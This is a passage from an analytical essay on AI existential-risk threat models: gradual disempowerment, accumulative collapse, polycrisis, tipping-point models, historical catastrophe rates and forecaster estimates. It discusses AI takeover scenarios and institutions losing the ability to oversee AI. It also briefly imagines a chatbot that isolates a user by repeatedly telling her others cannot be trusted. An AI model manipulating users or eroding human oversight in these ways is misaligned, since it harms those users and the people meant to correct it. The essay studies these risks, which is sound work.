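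None of this shows disempowerment at the scale of society, because by Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values within it. A whole population could therefore score perfectly on their measure while having no say in how its country is run. They suggest one way that individual disempowerment could lead to societal disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the people in those teams defer to the AI, more and more important work may stop reflecting human values. The study doesn't test whether this is happening, since it covers only single conversations with one company's product.

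### What the jobs data show

Employment figures bear on an early step in Kulveit's argument, in which employers stop needing people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, the central bank's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring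 in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The French results are less contradictory than they may look, because hiring can fall well before headcount does. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and the company hires a fifth fewer replacements than it needs, headcount falls by only 2 percent in the first year.

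Evidence of society-wide disempowerment would have to show that employers need people less in general and that institutions respond to them less. Even a clear effect on young workers wouldn't show this, because a graduate who can't find a job in software can still vote and may find other work.

Good employment figures wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The initial rise makes their argument hard to test early, which is a reason both to look for better indicators and not to be too confident in the argument.

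### Would people notice and correct course?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) says he thinks gradual scenarios leave out politics. He criticises Kulveit's account and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating disruptions for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people who lose their jobs or independence to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The Writers Guild of America has already used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI.

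Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. For example, he thinks the EU's tradition of social protection may help it absorb job losses.

He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it. Amodei's call to slow AI down might be a small example, since it responds to harms that AI has mostly not yet caused.

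History gives stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could delay change for decades. Later generations of workers did win the vote and better conditions, but Kulveit and colleagues would say this was partly because factories and armies needed them. If AI removes that need, the history of earlier machines becomes a less reliable guide.

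Duvenaud had answered a similar objection before Jedlička's paper appeared. He told 80,000 Hours that everyone can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as with a world war. He considers good AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, because they could help people see what is happening and work together. But he doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that is very good at organising protests.

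In replies to critics on an online forum, Duvenaud says the disagreement comes down to whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If every government in an arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree on a treaty, or they might invent more elaborate threats. He isn't certain which is more likely. If coordination is easy, he thinks "we might be fine", and he concedes that AI that faithfully serves its users might be enough to solve the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the stronger claim that such AI is "not sufficient".

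Culture makes Jedlička's position harder to defend, because people may not feel that they have lost anything. *Memetic Capture* points out that people judge culture by tastes and values that culture gave them. If AI gradually changes what people want, they may be content with the result and see no reason to vote against it or boycott anyone. This is plausible, but it also means that people's contentment isn't evidence for or against the claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare how people live and what they choose with and without heavy exposure to AI.

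### Why governments may not respond

Even if the public notices, its government may not act. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI that ranks information by how much attention it attracts could push sudden, emotional events to the top. Governments would then move money and staff from slow problems to the latest crisis. Analysts who could have noticed a slow loss of influence would leave, and officials with less expertise of their own would rely more on AI.

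Sahoo turns this into a model of a government's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

D is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI without deliberating. U is 1 in years when officials don't use their own capacity and 0 in other years. If they delegate everything and never use their own capacity, that capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. In the simulations, it takes about 18 years for governments to reach the point where rebuilding capacity is no longer feasible. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions extend this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work extend it to about 38.

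These timelines come from the model, and nobody has observed anything like them. Sahoo takes the two rates largely from research on outsourcing and on how skills fade, and tries a range of values for each. With full delegation and disuse, capacity halves in about two years at the highest rates and in more than thirteen years at the lowest. The larger problem is that this equation never lets capacity grow, so it assumes much of the irreversibility the model is supposed to explain.

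Real governments sometimes rebuild. South Korea strengthened its disease control after a MERS outbreak in 2015 and was better prepared for COVID-19. But that reform followed a visible crisis, and Sahoo plausibly argues that a slow loss of influence may never produce one.

### Is delegation a harm at all?

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies disagreed publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

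Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction fits the two-condition definition. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering wheel for an hour and can drive herself tomorrow. But a society could lose its influence by delegating thousands of such tasks, without deciding to let AI govern. Duvenaud expects that letting a human surgeon operate will come to seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". Each patient would be right to choose the machine, but after a generation of such choices there might be no human surgeons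 left.

Some people doubt that even a permanent loss of control would be bad. One argument is that if AI systems deserve moral concern, sharing the future with them might be less undesirable than it sounds. Duvenaud replies on the forum, "If so, can I have all your stuff?" His point is that anyone can make a takeover look good by adopting the winner's values, and the winner may not care about people in return. This doesn't settle whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, the loss might be less bad overall, but people would still have lost their influence. Indicators can track that influence even if people disagree about how much it is worth.

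### Indicators to track over years

Kulveit et al. and Sahoo suggest many measures of human influence. The table lists some of the more practical ones and adds another, the time it would take to run a service without AI.

| Indicator | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of national income that go to labour and to AI | Labour's share falls for years while AI's rises | People may live well on other income and keep their political power |
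| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A steady rise | Managers may formally approve choices that they haven't examined |
| Share of widely read or watched content that people mainly create | A steady fall | People may still choose freely what they read and watch |
| Challenges to AI recommendations in government, and how many succeed | Fewer challenges or fewer successes | AI may be making fewer mistakes |
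| How long experts stay in jobs that prevent future problems | Shorter stays | Better pay elsewhere may explain it |
| Time needed to run an essential service without AI | Longer each year | A planned drill may be easier than a real failure |

Successful challenges to AI decisions are better evidence of human influence than the existence of a complaints office. Sahoo warns that governments could set up formal channels for objections, then let AI systems review the objections and reject nearly all of them. The channels would make people more willing to accept AI decisions without giving them real influence.

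A government could, for example, set a threshold for loss of influence that is crossed when at least three of these measures stay at or below half their 2025 levels for five years in a row. Those numbers are arbitrary, but writing them down in advance would make it harder for officials to explain away each year's decline.

Governments could run regular drills to test part of the other condition, whether people can restore their influence. Each year, a tax office could have its staff process a sample of returns without AI and estimate how long a full switch back would take. If the estimate was three months in 2027, eight months in 2030 and two years in 2033, and the government could survive for only a year without tax revenue, a quick switch back would have become impossible at some point between 2030 and 2033, even if parliament still set every tax rate. The loss might not be permanent, since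 the office could retrain its staff while the AI kept processing returns. If several years of retraining failed, that would be much stronger evidence of a permanent loss.

A government that waited for proof that a loss of influence was permanent would act too late. It could instead act when independent forecasters put the chance of keeping or regaining influence below an agreed level, such as 95 percent. At that threshold, it would still be accepting a 5 percent chance of permanent loss. The Dutch dike example allowed the same chance of a flood, but a country can recover from a flood.

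Any such index would also have to distinguish whose influence it measures. If a hundred people directed all the AI systems in a country, the index for humans as a whole could stay high even though almost everyone had lost their influence. Statisticians could therefore publish separate figures for company owners, officials and ordinary voters.

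## Accumulated disruptions that end in collapse

Kasirzadeh describes a slow process that ends in collapse. Over many years, AI adds to fraud, unemployment, surveillance and distrust. None of these threatens civilisation alone, but together they leave society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived destroys it. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people could lose their influence without any visible breakdown.

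### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, which she finds in the work of Bostrom and Ord, a superintelligence causes extinction or permanent decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. The accumulative hypothesis is the slower process just described, in which a triggering event finally causes "unrecoverable collapse".

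The hypotheses differ in mechanism as well as speed. A superintelligence could reach nearly every important system, from factories to power grids, and each gain would help it make the next. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few parts of society. The damage spreads where those parts depend on one another, and society slowly loses its ability to correct itself. No single AI has to be superintelligent or seek power for this to happen.

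A figure in Kasirzadeh's paper shows the two routes as lines over time. The decisive line jumps, while the accumulative line climbs in a zigzag, with partial recoveries. The time axis has no units because she considers the timing uncertain. The figure is therefore consistent with a build-up of five years or fifty. If the axis covered several centuries, both lines would look like jumps.

She aims partly to connect researchers who study extinction with those who study harms such as discrimination and disinformation. The two groups often treat their subjects as separate, but if the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of these harms are early stages of the problems that extinction researchers study.

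### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for the harms it combines.

| Harm | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fakes make rational public debate nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens |
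| Surveillance and erosion of Trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth |
| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches are routine, and AI profiling leads to discrimination |

These harms make one another worse. Governments can't properly fund a basic income for the unemployed, partly because companies resist the necessary taxes. Surveillance provokes resistance, which leads governments to watch people more closely. The world economy has also split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, so countries are less able to cooperate.

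Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that were already unstable crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

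Kasirzadeh explains well why the blackout would do more damage in 2040 than in a society with stable markets and trusted authorities. Her scenario is less convincing as an example of a small trigger. She writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is fragile, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster in any year. She also says little about why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following century, though the collapse would count as existential only if they couldn't. Some of the harms in the table hardly matter to the story, and the pathogens, for example, play no part in the collapse.

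### Polycrisis and disempowerment spirals

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) looks more closely at how the harms interact. It divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that at first no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI seeks unlimited resources.

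He expects the harms to interact mainly because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may notice less of the damage and have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on what is wrong.

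Suppose a government can handle ten emergencies a year. It could cope with eight cyberattacks or eight riots, but if all sixteen came in the same year, six would go unanswered.

Bales's catastrophe could take forms other than collapse: a lasting concentration of power, a world run by competing AI systems that people can no longer steer, or an AI takeover that succeeds because society is too weak to resist. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, and argues only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to explore. He mostly sets aside the ways in which one harm could reduce another, such as a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation. That is reasonable in a study of how things could go badly wrong, but it means that readers can't use the paper to judge how likely they are to do so.

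*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a more general pattern in which a threat reduces its victim's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that bribes the police and frightens witnesses becomes harder to stop, which lets it bribe and frighten more people. The paper divides the ability to respond into noticing and understanding a problem, being able to act on it, and getting people to act together.

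Their "critical threshold" means the same as the point of no return, and they too expect it to come well before the end. They conclude that people who study existential risk should focus less on the final stage and more on small problems that are still easy to contain.

*Disempowerment spirals* also makes the broadest claim of the three works, that most existential risk probably has something of this pattern, and gives the least support for it, conceding, "We don't have a tight argument". The pattern is general enough to fit MIRI's takeover, Kulveit's disempowerment and the perfect storm, so it can't help us decide which to expect. Kasirzadeh's claim falls between the other two. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but puts no probability on either. The agreement between Bales and the essay isn't fully independent evidence,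 since he thanks Cotton-Barratt for help and is thanked in the essay.

### How a small shock can cause a large jump

All three accounts rely on the idea that slow damage can make a society much more vulnerable to collapse. Ecologists study similar changes in lakes, forests and coral reefs. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic case, in which a condition changes slowly until the system's current stable state no longer exists, and the system then moves to a different one.

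One of the simplest equations with this behaviour appears in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024):

dx/dt = μ + x²

To apply it to a society, let x be the level of disorder, dx/dt how fast disorder rises, and μ (mu) the background strain from problems such as unemployment and distrust. Zero is only a reference point on each scale, so values can be negative.

When μ is below zero, disorder can stay constant at two levels. The lower one, −√(−μ), is stable, because disorder returns to it after a small shock. The upper one, √(−μ), is a tipping level. If a shock pushes disorder above it, disorder rises faster and faster. As strain grows, the two levels move towards each other, and at μ = 0 they meet and disappear.

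| Strain (μ) | Smallest shock that tips the society | Time for a small disturbance to fade to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 3 months |
| −1 | 2 | 6 months |
| −0.25 | 1 | 1 year |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Above 0 | No shock needed | It doesn't fade |

Suppose strain starts at −4 and rises by 0.1 a year. A shock of 1.5 in year 20 does no lasting harm, but the same shock in year 36 tips the society into collapse. The largest shock the society can absorb shrinks by half over the first thirty years, then to zero over the next ten.

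The society may look calm for a while after strain passes zero. If strain stopped at 0.01, disorder would take about 29 years to climb from −1 to 1. If people brought strain back down to −1 within that time, disorder would return to its old level, so the point of no return can come many years after the tipping point. Hastings and colleagues describe the same possibility in coral reefs, where quick action could rescue a reef that has already tipped.

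Hastings and colleagues report that some ecosystems survive a slow change in conditions but tip if the same change happens quickly. If societies behave similarly, automation that removes 40 percent of jobs in ten years could cause a collapse that the same losses over fifty years would not. An analyst who recorded only the total number of jobs lost would miss this difference.

The equation shows that a small shock can have a large effect, but not that any real society works this way. It has only one variable, and nobody has measured μ for a country. It also lets disorder rise without limit, so it describes how a stable state disappears but not what replaces it or whether people could restore it.

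### From threshold crossings to extreme losses

Perrier uses a similar model to ask how likely very large losses are. In his version, a quantity α (alpha) varies at random, and the AI system jumps to a dangerous state if α exceeds a critical value. Losses are zero below that value and can be very large above it. He leaves open what α measures, but it might be computing power or the strength of attacks on the system's safeguards.

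In this set-up, large losses happen only after α exceeds its critical value, so they can't be more likely than that. If α has a 2 percent chance of exceeding the critical value, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 2 percent.

Perrier's main theorem goes further and equates the chance of a loss above a large amount y with the chance that α exceeds the critical value by at least a margin η(y). But it assumes that such a margin exists and shrinks to zero as y grows, which would make almost every crossing lead to unlimited losses. His formula for a typical tipping point implies that the margin grows instead, because losses increase with the distance past the critical value. If the loss is proportional to that distance, a loss a hundred times as large requires α to go a hundred times as far past it. In that case, extreme losses are unusually likely only if extreme values of α are too.

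The paper contains no data, and nothing in its model builds up over time. The model also sets losses below the critical value to zero, which leaves out the smaller harms that contribute most to collapse in Kasirzadeh's account. The paper's advice to find the dangerous quantities and keep them well below their critical values is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the disputed part of the theorem.

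### Trigger or build-up?

If a society collapsed after a cyberattack, investigators would have to decide how far back to look for causes. German scientists faced this choice after the June 2013 flood. *What made the June 2013 flood in Germany an exceptional event?* (Schröter, Kunz and colleagues, 2015) reports that it set a record for large-scale floods in the country for at least sixty years.

The rain that caused the flood was widespread and persistent but broke no records, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2013). May had been very wet, and by the end of the month soil moisture had reached highs across 40 percent of Germany. The ground could not absorb any more water, so the rain ran into the rivers.

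Zink, Thober and colleagues write in *Comparison of two extreme flood events in Germany in 2002 and 2013* that intense rainfall triggered the 2013 flood. Their daily charts begin ten days before the heaviest rain on 2 June, so they leave out most of May. Someone who looked only at rainfall over those days would blame the storm and miss the role of the wet spring, which two months of rainfall data would show. But the charts also include soil moisture, which reflects the earlier rain, so measuring it on one day can replace part of a longer window.

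The choice of timescale would also affect how investigators explained the perfect storm of 2040. If they examined only the final month, they would identify a cyberattack as the cause, and the obvious remedies would be better-protected power grids and tighter controls on AI that can hack. The causes over fifteen years would include job losses and distrust, which call for very different policies.

Both explanations can be true. In the tipping model, suppose a shock of 1.5 hits when strain is −0.25. The society would have survived a shock below 1, or the same shock if strain had been below about −0.56. Either change would have prevented the whole collapse, so we can't attribute, say, 60 percent of it to the trigger and 40 percent to the build-up.

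Whether it is better to block a trigger or make society more robust depends partly on how many other triggers could have done the same damage. Suppose a fragile society faces ten independent threats a year, each with a 5 percent chance of causing collapse. The yearly risk is 40 percent, and removing one threat lowers it only to 37 percent. Making society robust enough to cut each chance to 1 percent lowers the yearly risk to about 10 percent. But if one threat accounted for most of the risk, blocking it would be the better choice. Blocking a threat may also be much faster, since an electricity company can fix a security flaw in weeks, while restoring public trust may take a generation.

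Kasirzadeh wants governments to work on both decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Controlling the build-up at its source would be difficult because people want capable AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work has to come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

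Investigators are also likely to find the trigger first, because a cyberattack has a date and leaves records, while a loss of trust doesn't. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They imagine a chatbot that repeatedly tells a user that other people can't be trusted. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single reply. If the user became more isolated, it would also be hard to tell whether the chatbot had caused the isolation, the user had turned to it because she was already lonely, or both.

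They say that gradual harms aren't necessarily worse than sudden ones, and that repeated use can be good for people. Their comparison with social media suggests what to measure in AI, but it isn't evidence that AI is already doing this damage.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Under the accumulative hypothesis, disruptions become dangerous when they pass critical thresholds. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of these thresholds to later work, but suggests setting them through risk assessment, historical trends, expert agreement and regular updates. She responds to the objection that the whole process is too complex to predict by arguing that taking complexity seriously is an advantage, because it leads researchers to look for interactions and early warning signs.

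The tipping model gives some support to this reply. Recovery slows as strain approaches zero, so researchers could in principle detect the danger in advance without knowing exactly where the threshold is. *Network resilience* (2020) lists slower recovery and larger fluctuations among the signs that precede this type of shift in ecosystems. But other types of shift have no typical warning signs, and nobody knows which type a social collapse would be. Hastings and colleagues add that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have. Records of public trust or institutional strength are unlikely to be much better.

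A more serious worry is that the accumulative hypothesis could fit any outcome. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that nobody can test arguments for existential risk from AI in general, according to a reconstruction of his reasoning in *Why They Disagree* (2025). The accumulative hypothesis seems especially open to this objection. If society survives a shock, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the damage hasn't built up enough yet. The zigzag line in Kasirzadeh's figure allows for recoveries, and the time axis has no units, so there is no date by which a collapse should have happened.

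Kasirzadeh's defenders could answer by making predictions about the build-up to a collapse. If AI is making societies more fragile, they should take longer to recover from similar shocks as they use more of it. Researchers could record how long hospitals, payments and electricity take to return to normal after outages of similar size. If the average rose from ten days to fifteen over a decade of heavy AI use, and countries that used less AI showed no such change, that would count in favour of the hypothesis, while a fall to six days would count against it. Kasirzadeh also proposes computer simulations, but these can only show what follows from their assumptions.

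Societies have often recovered from disruption, which is a further reason for doubt. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) even found that repeated disruption made populations more resilient, in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. A series of moderate AI accidents might likewise teach governments and companies how to cope with a larger one.

Kasirzadeh replies that earlier collapses were more local, whereas today's world is so connected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect crises to spread, but a weaker reason to expect them to last forever. The same connections carried vaccines and money to places that needed them, and most economies recovered within a few years.

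Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out self-correction, but he also warns against survivorship bias. Because we live in a society that escaped earlier technological traps, we may overestimate our chances of escaping the next one. He adds that AI more intelligent than people could disrupt self-correction in ways no earlier technology has.

Much of the disagreement is about whether recovery keeps pace with the shocks. Suppose equal shocks arrive every five years in the recovery model used earlier for the sudden and slow hazards. With a time constant of two years, total damage never rises much above that of a single shock, but with a time constant of ten years, it eventually reaches about two and a half times that level after each shock. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on AI making shocks more frequent or larger, or recovery slower.

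Policies that speed up recovery would help whichever of these is true. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop one kind of trigger, and teaching people to judge what they read, which could slow part of the build-up. The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

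## Counting deaths within a fixed number of years

Most counts of past catastrophes, and most forecasts of future ones, are based on deaths. Historians can estimate how many people died in a famine, and forecasters can agree in advance on the death toll that would settle a question. But anyone who counts this way must decide how many deaths make a catastrophe and how quickly they must occur, and a time limit can exclude some of the worst events in history.

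### A historical count

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a historical starting point for forecasts of AI risk. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when the event began: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

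He then made a stricter list of events that lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1 percent of humanity. Only 17 remain: 8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics. All six cases of forced labour drop out. Since 1500 there have been 51 events on the longer list and 11 on the strict one, which Steinhardt gives as 0.11 and 0.02 a year. (Over 523 years, 51 events come to nearer 0.10.)

This comparison changes two limits at once, so it doesn't show how much the limit on duration matters. An earlier draft, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, includes dates and death tolls for the larger wars, famines and epidemics, so the limits can be applied one at a time. Ten entries describe events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity but took longer than ten years. The limit on deaths alone therefore cuts the 85 events to about 27, and the limit on duration removes ten more. The Taiping Rebellion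 in China accounts for two of the ten, because Steinhardt lists it as both a war and a famine.

The same calculation for the years since 1500 gives these rates.

| Share of humanity killed | Any duration | Under ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 0.10 a year | 0.08 a year |
| At least 1% | 0.03 a year | 0.02 a year |

The limit on duration removes roughly a fifth of the events at the lower death threshold and about a third at the higher one. It also removes six of the ten deadliest entries in the draft because they lasted longer than ten years. These include the Mongol conquests (9.3 percent of humanity over two centuries), the European colonisation of the Americas (5.2 percent) and the fall of China's Ming dynasty (4.7 percent).

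The draft tables leave out forced labour, so they don't show which limit removed those six cases. But the Atlantic slave trade, for example, lasted more than three centuries, so a ten-year limit would have excluded it however many people died.

### An event's length is not a window

Steinhardt describes a strict catastrophe as one that kills 1 percent of humanity "within a decade". His rule is narrower than this description because it excludes any event that lasts longer than a decade, however many people die in its worst ten years. The Black Death would not have qualified if it had lasted another five years, even though it would have killed more people.

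The Taiping Rebellion killed about 2.2 percent of humanity between 1850 and 1864. At least half of those deaths must have occurred in either the first ten years or the last ten, so at least 1.1 percent of humanity died within some ten-year period. A hydrologist's sliding window would have identified that period. Notes in the draft suggest that the Mongol conquests would also pass if one looked only at their worst five years, which the notes guess killed 1.5 to 2 percent. Spreading the deaths evenly over the main 133 years of conquest gives only 0.3 percent for five years, so that guess depends on how concentrated the killing was.

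The result also depends on what the list's editors treated as one event. The draft has a single entry for four famines in China between 1810 and 1849, which together killed 45 million people. Counted as one 39-year event, they exceed the ten-year limit. But the deadliest of the four must have killed at least 11 million people, or about 1.1 percent of humanity, and could have qualified for the strict list on its own.

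### What the lists leave out

Steinhardt thinks the record very likely has reporting bias. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Smaller events are probably missing too. Among fast events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, he finds that a death toll ten times as high is about a tenth as likely. If that pattern held for smaller events, fast events that killed at least 0.1 percent would occur about 0.2 times a year, but he finds only 0.08. Either the pattern changes for smaller events or the lists miss more than half of them.

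A count of catastrophes may miss slow harms, because people don't usually think of them as events. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, or almost 1 percent of humanity every decade. A count built from lists of wars, famines, epidemics in the usual sense, natural disasters and cases of forced labour would not include those deaths.

Steinhardt uses the same pattern to estimate the chance of much larger catastrophes. If events that kill 1 percent happen 0.02 times a year, events that kill 10 percent should happen about 0.002 times a year, which is a 5 percent chance over 25 years. Only two events in his data were that deadly, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two events in about two thousand years is half the rate he uses, and would give a 2.5 percent chance. With so few cases, either figure is reasonable.

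He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points over those 25 years. This figure is his own judgement, based partly on what AI has in common with past causes of mass death. AI can copy itself and adapt like a pathogen, and many copies could work together like an army. But he also notes that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, and that AI might help prevent famines.

### Do things usually end slowly?

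A death count with a ten-year limit may be a poor guide to severity, because the history of empires and species gives some reason to think that the worst outcomes aren't usually fast.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum roughly surveyed how long empires took to fall, measured from when they last flourished. Most took decades or centuries, and few collapsed quickly. The five great mass extinctions took far longer. Estimates for the one that ended the dinosaurs run from 1,000 to 71,000 years, and for the deadliest, about 250 million years ago, from 200,000 to 15 million years. The writer had low confidence in the numbers, many of which came from quick searches, but thought that anyone who expects extinction within weeks should have strong evidence.

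Readers raised several objections, some of them strong. Fossils can't show whether a species died out in a year or a thousand years. A mass extinction also consists of thousands of separate extinctions, each of which may have been quick. One reader recalled graphs of whale, elephant and rhinoceros populations that fall steeply once people arrive with better weapons or ships. Another argued that we can learn little from the fall of Rome about an age in which a single bomb can destroy a city. People can usually adapt to a slow decline, so the disasters most likely to kill everyone may be the fast ones. A closer comparison for an AI takeover might be a coup, which usually takes days.

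The survey found weak signs that empires have been falling faster over time. This supports the readers who expect modern collapses to be quicker, but it doesn't show how much quicker.

Steinhardt's study of extinctions includes a case that fits AI better than Rome does, because a more capable species caused much of the damage. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34 percent of mammal species died out, when about 4 percent would have been normal for that length of time. Among mammals weighing over a tonne, 79 percent of species disappeared. The review he relies on concludes that people were the main cause in many places and that a changing climate made things worse. On the continents, human hunters wiped out most of these animals over several thousand years, by killing slightly more each year than were born.

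A population of 100,000 animals that shrinks by 0.09 percent a year loses less than 1 percent in every decade, so no ten-year count would cause alarm. Yet after 10,000 years only about a dozen animals are left. The analogy is weak in that people, unlike the animals, can notice such a trend and act on it.

I would not read these histories as showing that an AI catastrophe will be slow.

 They are a reason to avoid definitions that can only count fast ones.

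### Ten percent of humanity in five years

Forecasters have mostly used definitions with a time limit. The best-known example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

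Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The organisers asked about extinction separately, and asked both questions for several dates. The five-year window applies to the deaths, while the longest forecast horizon runs to 2100.

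The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

Ten percent of humanity is now about 800 million people, and very few events in history have killed that share of the population within five years. The Second World War killed 3 or 4 percent. The Black Death killed 27 percent in seven years, so it must have passed 10 percent within some five-year period. The Plague of Justinian killed 15 percent in eight years and may have passed the threshold, depending on how the deaths were spread over those years. A future process that killed 100 million people a year for thirty years would kill 3 billion but would not meet the threshold, because only 500 million would die in any five-year period.

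According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on these questions, but we can't tell from this which group to believe about 2100. The participants most worried about AI had made unusually extreme predictions for the long run but not for the short run, so short-run results can do little to confirm or refute those long-run predictions.

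*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2026, the mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. This is close to what the tournament's experts had said in 2022, though the Metaculus question is a little broader.

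### Sceptics and worried forecasters over a thousand years

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023, reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (the study by Tetlock and colleagues mentioned earlier in connection with takeover warnings). It brought together eleven people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned about it. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, but hardly changed their minds. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

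"Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Nobody will ever check whether a collapse lasts that long, so the million-year figure is effectively a numerical way of saying "permanent".

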